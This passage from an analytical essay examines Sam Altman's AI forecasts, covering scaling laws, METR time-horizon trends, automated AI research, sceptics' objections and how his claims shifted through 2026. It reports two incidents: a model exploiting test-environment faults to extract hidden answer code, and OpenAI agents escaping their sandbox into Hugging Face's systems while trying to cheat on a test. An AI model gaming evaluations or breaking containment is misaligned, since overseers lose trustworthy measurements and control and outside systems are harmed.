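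All of these men run companies that need investors to believe in fast progress. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that firms had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University's more charitable explanation was that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join such companies. Either way, agreement among the heads of AI companies is weaker evidence than agreement among people chosen at random from the field. The heads do not all agree, either. According to Lockwood, the chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu said AGI was more than ten years away.

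### Independent forecasts

Researchers outside the companies were generally more cautious. TIME cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the largest up to that point, in which they gave a 10 percent chance that AI could outperform humans on most tasks by 2027 if science continued without interruption. The survey's actual question was stricter, covering every possible task, and the researchers gave a 50 percent chance of that by 2047. The survey predates GPT-5 and the reasoning models.

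Barfield reports that in another survey, published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That opinion is about a method and doesn't include a date, so a respondent could still expect a new technique to produce AGI by 2030, or expect today's methods to produce astonishing discoveries without producing AGI. Neither view conflicts with what Altman said in Berlin.

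*The Atlantic*'s 2023 profile of Altman, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, reports that the median guess for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, had moved from around 2050 to around 2026 in three and a half years. A crowd that revises its estimate by about 24 years that quickly is reacting strongly to recent news, so its current median deserves only moderate trust.

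By late 2026, some independent forecasters were giving probabilities for much more ambitious events than Altman had forecast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the researcher Ege Erdil about whether a burst of rapid AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent, and Erdil put it at around 20 percent.

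Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which means he thinks it is as likely to come after that year as before it. Part of the 13-year gap is because they are forecasting different events. Full automation requires AI and robots to do all the work that people now do, including plumbing and nursing, and a system could outthink every expert well before factories had built enough robots for that.

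Altman's sentence is compatible with both forecasts. Someone who shares Erdil's median of 2040 could still be very surprised if 2030 arrived without a model that does some things people cannot. Erdil also made two predictions for 2027 that almost anyone can check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

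## Why does he expect uneven models to pass people by 2030?

Altman gave Burgard a forecast with very little argument behind it. His essays supply most of the reasoning, and together with the interview they amount to roughly this:

1. Models improved steeply between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and September 2025. (Berlin interview)
2. There is no sign of a slowdown, and progress will stay "extremely steep". (Berlin interview)
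3. More computing power and better training keep adding ability. (His essays)
4. AI will do a growing share of AI research, which will make progress faster still. (His essays)
5. So the gaps in today's models need not last. (Implied. In the interview he said only that the unevenness would continue "for a while".)

In the interview, Altman points only to a trend, and trends can stop. Airliners got faster for decades, but their speed has stayed roughly the same since about 1960. A forecast that AI will keep improving until 2030 therefore needs reasons beyond the trend, and Altman gives his in the essays.

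The argument also supports Altman's own sentence about 2030 better than it supports the headlines. Models could do some things people cannot just by improving at what they already do best, but to surpass human intelligence in general, they would also have to improve where they are weak.

### Computing power and data

A language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training grows. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to this:

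L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A and B are constants.

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D. With ten times as much, a company can make both the model and its training text about 3.2 times as large. This shrinks the second term by 32 percent and the third by 28 percent. Another tenfold increase removes about 30 percent of what is left of the two terms.

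Altman drew on this kind of result in *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, where he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in ability therefore takes ten times the resources of the one before. Steady progress needs exponential growth in resources unless better methods make up the difference, so "no sign of slowing" is partly a statement about spending. In the seven months before Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, OpenAI had announced a huge build-out with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung, Oracle and others.

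L is an average over all the text, so the formula predicts the overall error but not which abilities will improve. If only one sentence in a hundred thousand depends on knowing what is behind the sofa, a model can lower its average error a great deal without learning that.

### Practice with rewards

In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman describes reinforcement learning as practice, where a model that has already learned a lot about the world applies that knowledge to problems in many settings.

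Suppose a model tries a hard equation sixteen times and gets it right twice, and both times it happened to check an intermediate result. Training makes every step of those two attempts slightly more likely and every step of the failed ones slightly less likely. Over many thousands of problems, the effects of irrelevant steps tend to cancel out, leaving habits that help generally, such as checking a result, trying a simpler case or abandoning a bad start. If all sixteen attempts fail, training has no success to reinforce, so the trainers need hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. As the model improves, they can give it harder ones.

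This method could grow very quickly at first because it used only a small part of the computing budget. If it takes 2 percent, a company can increase it tenfold and spend only 18 percent more in total. Once it takes half, the same increase would make the total 5.5 times as large. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

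Scaling up practice had already disappointed some people by the time of the interview. ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting models to manage eight-hour programming tasks by then, but GPT-5 managed tasks of only about two hours. He also estimated that progress on such tasks was around 50 percent faster than its historical rate, so Altman had good reason to say he saw no slowdown.

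### Carrying the trend to the end of 2029

Those figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50 percent success. METR times skilled people on software tasks and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve that can be written as

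P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. But among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

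On METR's long-run trend, the horizon doubles every 196 days. The 1,607 days from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to the end of 2029 allow 8.2 doublings, or growth by a factor of 294. GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes would grow to about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work.

This answer depends heavily on the inputs. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes with a larger set of tasks, giving a range from 117 to 480. It also found much shorter doubling times among newer models. The table carries each version forward, counting 2,000 working hours to the year:

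| GPT-5's horizon | Doubling time | Result for 20 November 2026 | Result for 31 December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 minutes | 196 days (since 2019) | 12 hours | 670 hours, or 4 months' work |
| 214 minutes | 196 days (since 2019) | 19 hours | 1,050 hours, or 6 months' work |
| 214 minutes | 131 days (since 2023) | 43 hours | 17,600 hours, or 9 years' work |
| 214 minutes | 89 days (since 2024) | 139 hours | 970,000 hours, or 490 years' work |

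The last figure makes no sense as a description of any job. Over four years, the choice between two doubling times that METR has published changes the result more than 900-fold.

November 2026 is a better test because METR updated its measurements that month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is close to the 43 hours in the 131-day row and far above what the long-run trend gives.

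Progress surprised even people who follow these measurements professionally. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The close match in November is partly luck. METR had changed its tasks, so the 40 hours and the 214 minutes are not directly comparable. With the older tasks, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) also calculated that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor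 of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these exploits.

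Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Leading models' time horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and early 2025. The 131-day doubling time therefore includes a period when horizons could grow quickly without much new ability, which makes it a less reliable guide to 2029. It still deserves to be taken seriously, because horizons also grew quickly in 2026, when the tasks were much longer.

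Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR compares the model with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who has worked on the code for years. A model that fails half the time would also be too unreliable for much work, although METR reports similar trends at 80 percent success. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but very different horizons.

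The measure also excludes tasks that no human can complete, because it needs a human completion time for every task. This omission matters more for Altman's forecast. A nine-year horizon would mean that a model can do very long pieces of human work, but Altman predicted "things that we ourselves cannot do". The extrapolation supports that only if we also assume that someone who can do nine years of research in a few days will find things other people have not.

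### An AI intern and an AI researcher

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be that it can speed up AI research. If AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, he argued, progress would obviously be very different. He called the help that AI already gave researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In the full version, AI would do the research that produces better AI, which would then do that research even better.

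On a livestream in October 2025, about a month after the Berlin interview, he gave dates for this. He said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* adds that the company finished converting into a public benefit corporation the same day, which made it easier to raise capital.

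OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman used those words at the company's developer conference on 29 September.

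Much of the evidence is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices customers pay. Together, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown greatly over that period. Several teams noticed that fewer researchers were coming to their help sessions, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

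These numbers don't measure research, because an agent that runs for eight hours and produces something useless still adds a workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's figures on success are more relevant. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. The definition allows human direction, so these results are compatible with it, but they are weak evidence that agents can do tasks of "a few days", which are several times longer.

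Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. METR's estimate of a working week gives the claim some independent support, though it was based on clean tasks. OpenAI seems to have met a modest goal roughly on time, but calling the system an intern seems to overstate its abilities, since a human intern usually needs less supervision by the end of the summer.

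The second goal is much harder because a researcher also decides what to investigate. When OpenAI sorted agents' work by type, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. The work left to people limits how fast research can go. If AI did half of all research work instantly, research would go twice as fast. At 80 percent it would go five times as fast, and at 95 percent twenty times. To reach Altman's decade of research in a year, AI would have to take over at least 90 percent of the work, including many of the decisions about what to investigate.

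The best outside evidence that research is already speeding up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. That would mean AI's work alone raised the pace to between 1.5 and 2 times the old speed.

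Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly. Even so, by November 2026 measurements supported Altman's claim about AI research, which had been mostly a promise in 2025.

### Does a rising average close the gaps?

Companies could keep improving models at mathematics and programming until 2030 while other abilities stayed poor. The scaling formula predicts only average error, which can fall even if some abilities don't improve, and training with rewards works best where a computer can check the answer.

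The reply is that companies can see the gaps and train for them. Brockman gave the example of OpenAI's models, which did very well in programming competitions but had never dealt with the messy code that real companies have. Around mid-2025, a team began listing these shortcomings and building practice environments where the model had to cope with disorder and interruptions. Brockman said OpenAI had since caught up with its competitors.

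In 2026, models caught up with people or came close on tests such as the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles and one that involves picturing a room. This supports the reply for gaps that a test can measure.

The results on judgment are much less encouraging. METR's November update included open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The models also still did not learn from daily work in a lasting way.

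Success on such tasks is hard to define and slow to confirm. It may take two years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and a model can't train on ten thousand attempts if each one takes that long to mark.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) supports this point with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, or about five doublings, it would delay Altman's timetable by less than two years, with horizons doubling every 131 days. But Naam also reports that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, benchmark trends will be a bad guide to when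 AI can do ordinary jobs.

### Are new ideas needed?

Several prominent researchers think that present methods will not get there, for different reasons.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and left in 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for ten thousand hours, and said that a student who did well after a hundred hours would probably have the better career.

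Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding members, told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away. He listed abilities that models still lacked, including continual learning. He also criticised reinforcement learning, because a reward at the end of a long attempt gives very little information about which steps were good. If a model makes a silly mistake on the way to a right answer, training reinforces the mistake too.

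Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, goes further and thinks large language models are the wrong way to reach human-level AI. A small child learns how objects move and fall by watching them, and LeCun doubts that a system that mainly predicts text can gain the same understanding. He wants to build systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world. Marcus, who criticized pure scaling after GPT-5's launch, has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

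Brockman, OpenAI's president, rejects LeCun's view. He told Kantrowitz that the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they would reach AGI. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on them, Brockman replied "absolutely, yes" and said that anyone in this field has to make choices and place a bet.

Altman has conceded a good deal to the sceptics. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later he called this a spiritual statement, not a literal one. He said AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though he didn't think it needed a big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces both remarks.

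This weakens the claim that more computing power and better training will be enough, unless "better training" includes ideas that nobody has had yet. It also makes the date harder to defend. If AGI needs ten such breakthroughs and each independently has a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all ten arrive by then is only 35 percent. At 95 percent each, it is 60 percent.

Altman would presumably answer that AI will help find the breakthroughs. His forecast then depends mostly on the claim about automated research, which requires models to succeed where they are still weakest. Running a thousand experiments is useful, but somebody has to notice which unexpected result is worth pursuing.

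The evidence from 2026 on the sceptics' arguments is mixed. It barely tests Marcus's claim about pure scaling, because companies also relied on reinforcement learning and on software that manages a model's memory. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than humans in the real scenes of one spatial test, which counts against LeCun's doubts, but its poor results at navigation lend them some support. Sutskever's complaint fits the failures of judgment well, but it fits less well with the same model learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person. Karpathy's decade runs to about 2035, so a single year can't refute it, although progress on long tasks has been faster than a ten-year wait would suggest.

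The four objections apply to the claim that AI will surpass people in general, but none directly contradicts the sentence about 2030. Models had already begun to attempt mathematical discoveries that people cannot make, and a model could succeed without ever learning the way a child does.

### Will chips and power run short?

If each step in ability needs ten times the resources of the last, growth has to reach a limit. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 trillion after three more steps, unless computing became cheaper or methods improved.

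Altman does not dispute the shortage. When Cowen asked him in October 2025 what he would want more of to have more computing power, he answered "Electrons". He expected natural gas to supply the electricity in the short term, and fusion and solar power to supply it in the long term, according to Conversations with Tyler.

His reply to the objection is that AI's growth will help to fund and build its further expansion. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he described income from AI financing more data centres, and robots eventually running the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, to make more robots. He told Cowen that earlier chips might help to design their successors. Robots that can run a mine are an ambitious goal for 2030, whereas financing data centres with AI income requires only customers and willing investors.

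OpenAI was short of computing power in 2026. It gave up video generation, and Brockman said the company would not have enough computing power even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Chips were so scarce that when new security rules in August cut the computing power used for training Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week, researchers quickly moved other work onto the free machines, making up about 85 percent of the drop, according to OpenAI's data.

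But the shortage had not visibly slowed the best models. The blog post predicted a slowdown because reinforcement learning would take up too much of the budget. That slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, when the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. Companies seem to have protected their strongest models by giving up other products.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, with electricity the tightest constraint and chip production close behind. If that is right, training runs could keep growing for several more years, and physical limits may start to matter more around 2030, the date in Altman's forecast.

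## How has his account changed since the interview?

Altman has revised his account of AI several times since the Berlin interview, mostly upwards. Nine statements from 2026 show how it developed:

| When and where | Model he meant | What he claimed | What he conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Forbes | None named | AGI "basically" built, or very close | He did not mean it literally |
| February, New Delhi | The coming generation | AGI "pretty close" | The world is not prepared |
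| July, Relentless podcast | None named | We are "in the singularity" | Nothing in the published quotations |
| July, Invest Like the Best podcast | GPT-5.6 | Hard to say what it can't do | It does not keep learning or do complex physical tasks |
| August, David Senra's show | The newest models | Already quite smart | People and firms change slowly |
| August, TIME | An internal system | AGI by the end of 2026 | OpenAI did not have it yet |
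| September, Axios | Current and coming models | "Superhuman in many of their capabilities" | Safety work will set the pace |
| November, Abu Dhabi | AI in general | Mostly smarter than the smartest scientist | Electricity is short, and people must stay in control |
| December, a16z podcast | The next generation | Inventions that used to be impossible | Self-improving AI may go badly for people |

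Quiroz-Gutierrez based the Fortune rerun of 21 June on quotations from 2025, so anyone who took it for news would have thought Altman more cautious than he was by then. Four months earlier, Altman had told an audience in New Delhi that AGI was close.

### Is it AGI yet?

Altman made the first and boldest of these claims to Richard Nieva, who wrote the Forbes profile *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future*, dated 3 February 2026. According to Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman*, he said that OpenAI had basically built AGI, then took the remark back a few days later, calling it merely "spiritual".

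His later description of that period suggests he was right to back down. In November he said that at the start of 2026, AI had mostly been unable to do a lot of white-collar jobs. AI with that limitation falls well short of AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

In New Delhi later in February, Altman said AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday, and that progress inside the leading AI companies was faster than he had expected. He also suggested that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Because this forecast is about total capacity, a single system that outthought every scientist might not fulfil it, but ten billion copies of a model that reasons like an average office worker might, even if no copy was smarter than Altman. Altman gave no unit for intellectual capacity, so it would be hard to tell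 whether the forecast had come true.

By late July, Altman was talking about a particular model, GPT-5.6. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙, is a Chinese transcript of his interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best. In the interview, Altman found it hard to say what GPT-5.6 could not do, but he thought it still fell short of AGI because it could not keep learning in real time or carry out complex physical tasks by itself.

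He had named continuous learning as what GPT-5 was missing almost a year earlier, so his assessment of that gap had not changed. The physical tasks make his standard stricter than some published ones. The definition under which GPT-5 scored 57 percent, for example, covers only mental abilities. Altman also admitted that people keep raising the standard for AGI, and said that he and his colleagues in 2019 would certainly have called the models of 2026 AGI. By that account, he has raised his own standard too.

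Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders in August for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), in Latent Space's newsletter for AI engineers, summarises Altman's estimate in that interview as a declaration of AGI "achieved internally" by December 2026. That forecast is easier to fulfil than it sounds, because OpenAI would decide whether its own system qualified, and outsiders could not test an unreleased system.

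According to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, executives at OpenAI considered the company 80 percent of the way to AGI. That estimate depends on knowing how much work there is in total. If the remaining 20 percent includes continual learning, which had been on Altman's list for a year, it might take longer than the first 80 percent.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

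Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast a few days earlier, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). This is a machine-written blog post that cites The Guardian, so the quote may not be exact. Altman made a similar but milder point in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published on 15 September. The magazine's editor, Alyson Shontell, read him roughly the charter's definition and asked whether he agreed. He said yes, then added that many people use very different definitions and that getting "too hung up" on them can obscure how much is happening.

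Within about three weeks, Altman had given a date for AGI, dismissed the term and accepted a definition of it. These positions conflict if AGI is a threshold that a company crosses on a particular day, but they conflict less if he thinks of it as a long stretch of gradual progress, as he has described it since 2024. In that case, his year-end date mainly indicates when OpenAI expects to feel comfortable using the term.

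### In the singularity, or on its eve?

During the same summer, Altman started using the term "singularity", which means a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in a 2005 book, in which he expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

In late July, Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He recalled that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to live to see it.

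He was speaking days after a serious accident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and they got out by chaining together several previously unknown software flaws. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also reported his remark in connection with the attack. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that included the attack among recent advances.

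Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, disagreed. He told Fortune that escaping the sandbox would be only one part of a singularity. The other would be AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The agents were still trying to complete a task people had given them, though in a way nobody had intended, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

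Jackson's objection is sound, but it may not apply to what Altman meant. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had described a gradual transformation in which each new ability soon becomes routine, so for him the singularity doesn't require a rebellion or any sudden break. The drawback of this looser definition is that almost any year of fast progress would qualify.

Altman's own statements don't fit a single timetable either. The Relentless episode and the Invest Like the Best interview came out within days of each other. Altman said in one that the singularity had begun and in the other that AGI was still a little way off. In Kurzweil's scheme, and in most people's, human-level AI comes before the singularity.

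By December, Altman was instead describing the singularity as still to come. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on an episode of The a16z Show released on 6 December, he said San Francisco's AI enthusiasts were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". AI had not become weaker in between, so in both remarks he seems to be using the word to express a mood rather than to measure AI's progress.

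### From himself to the smartest scientists

In the Berlin interview, Altman said GPT-5 was smarter than he was and, he thought, smarter than a lot of other people. On 2 November 2026, he compared AI with top scientists instead, telling an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that it had mostly been less smart than "our smartest scientist" at the start of the year, but that "now it's mostly smarter than them" (The Express Tribune, *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says*, 2026).

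Altman had strengthened his claim by changing "in many ways" to "mostly" and by making the comparison with the best scientist available instead of a company director. The new claim is also far harder to believe without evidence, because a leading chemist knows much more chemistry than an educated outsider and can also tell which experiments are worth doing.

Altman again named no task or test. "Mostly" might mean on most questions a scientist could be asked, or in most of the abilities that science requires, and a model could easily meet the first standard but not the second. "Our smartest scientist" could mean the smartest at OpenAI or the smartest anywhere, and the headline is based on the second reading.

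He was more careful about ordinary work, saying that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts" of white-collar jobs but not that it can do whole jobs. He had drawn the same distinction between tasks and jobs for Burgard. His two November claims therefore describe a model that outthinks Nobel laureates but still can't do a whole white-collar job, which is an extreme version of the uneven abilities he described in Berlin.

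His forecast date also moved, from 2030 to the end of 2026. Much of that apparent four-year shift is because the forecasts were about different things. The one for 2030 was about models that do "things that we ourselves cannot do", and the one for 2026 was about AGI.

His remarks about discovery allow a fairer comparison. In Berlin, Altman had treated discoveries beyond human reach as a sign of superintelligence. At a preview of Astra for important customers, he said he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", according to Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*. He called that "a very AGI-like thing". In December he said current models were "obviously capable of net new discovery" and that the next generation would use large amounts of computing power to invent what had previously been impossible.

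Altman's date for roughly the same achievement moved earlier, from a deadline of 2030 to the next generation of models. He also described it more modestly, as something AGI-like rather than superintelligence. One reason for the earlier date is that an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which Altman told Fortune he had not expected so soon.

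He became vaguer about what would follow. His December examples ranged from video games and new chips to space elevators and nanobots, and he said the order was probably very unpredictable but the trend seemed certain. Sanders reports that he could not say whether models much smarter than people would bring the equivalent of a hundred years of progress or a thousand. He expected advances in biology and medicine next, including an end to the common cold, but admitted that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up a field where experiments are slow and data are scarce.

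### What stands in the way?

In 2025, Altman's answer to this question was mostly about what models could not do. During 2026 he talked more and more about obstacles outside the models.

He discussed one of them at length with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) gives the conversation in Chinese. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Altman expected it to upend the software industry quickly. He now thought he had been wrong about the speed, because people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. He said everyone in the field, himself included, had been too aggressive about timelines, and that he was partly glad of the delay because it makes the change gentler.

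He offered himself as an example. OpenAI's agent Codex could handle much of his routine computer work, yet he still clicked through his email, copied text between chat programs and kept to-do lists, as he had for 20 years. He blamed this mainly on the products. Smartphones before the iPhone, such as the Palm Treo he had owned, already had most of the necessary technology, but nobody had yet combined it in a way that changed people's habits.

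Altman also told Senra that his biggest limitation at that point was how little AI knew about him and his company. He can't read every internal message or customer complaint, and he would like an agent that reads them all and advises him on decisions. He presented this as a product design problem, but it is at least partly the old gap in continuous learning, because an assistant that learned on the job would pick up much of this knowledge by itself.

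Altman named yet another obstacle at a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 2 September, when he told Allen that OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people intend. He had already said in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, that the industry might have to slow down so that society could adapt to each new level of ability. In Abu Dhabi, by contrast, he described electricity as the main bottleneck.

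These obstacles have different effects. Weak continuous learning can keep a model from being AGI. Old habits don't affect whether a model is AGI, but they can keep even a very capable one from changing the economy for years. Safety problems may lead a company to hold back a model that works well. Altman's shift towards habits and safety is therefore a sign that he is confident in the models' abilities, although in July he still named two that were missing.

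### What does OpenAI stand to gain?

Altman makes these statements as the head of a company that needs a great deal of money. The Forbes profile put OpenAI's value at $500 billion. Later that February, the company announced $110 billion in new investment, one of the largest sums a private company has ever sought, so it was raising money when he spoke to Forbes and in New Delhi. It also plans to sell shares to the public, and Fortune asked in an April headline whether being "a drama company" would hurt its chances.

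On Invest Like the Best, Altman said that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would be enough to pay for training new models. Investors might believe in revenue that large if they expect AI to outthink the best scientists, but they have little reason to if they expect it to remain a useful office tool.

Altman also made some of these statements around the time OpenAI was selling a product or announcing a deal. He described Astra as AGI-like to customers who were about to be offered it. On the day he told the Abu Dhabi conference that AI was mostly smarter than the smartest scientists, OpenAI announced partnerships there with the technology group G42 and the state oil company ADNOC. He also tended to name an obstacle that his listeners could help with, talking about safety to government ministers and electricity to energy executives.

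Altman did not own a stake in OpenAI as of February 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?* (2026), a summary of a Forbes podcast about the profile. His personal interest is less direct because a higher share price would not have enriched him as it does most founders, though his position and influence depend heavily on the company's success.

The original terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its most important early backer, gave OpenAI an unusual reason to care about the word AGI. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Declaring AGI could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology.

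The companies weakened this clause in October 2025, a month after the Berlin interview. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But verification would still have ended both OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

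In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended the contract again, so that the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI. OpenAI now shares revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

When Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, the word still had contractual consequences, and a literal claim would have raised the question of why the company wasn't asking the panel to verify it. That would have been a good reason to call the statement spiritual, but there is no evidence that it was his reason, and he may just have spoken loosely. By August, when he expected AGI within months, declaring it no longer reduced what OpenAI owed Microsoft. The old clause therefore can't explain that forecast or Brockman's welcome to the AGI era, though a wish to promote a new model could explain both.

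### He has also asked for restraint

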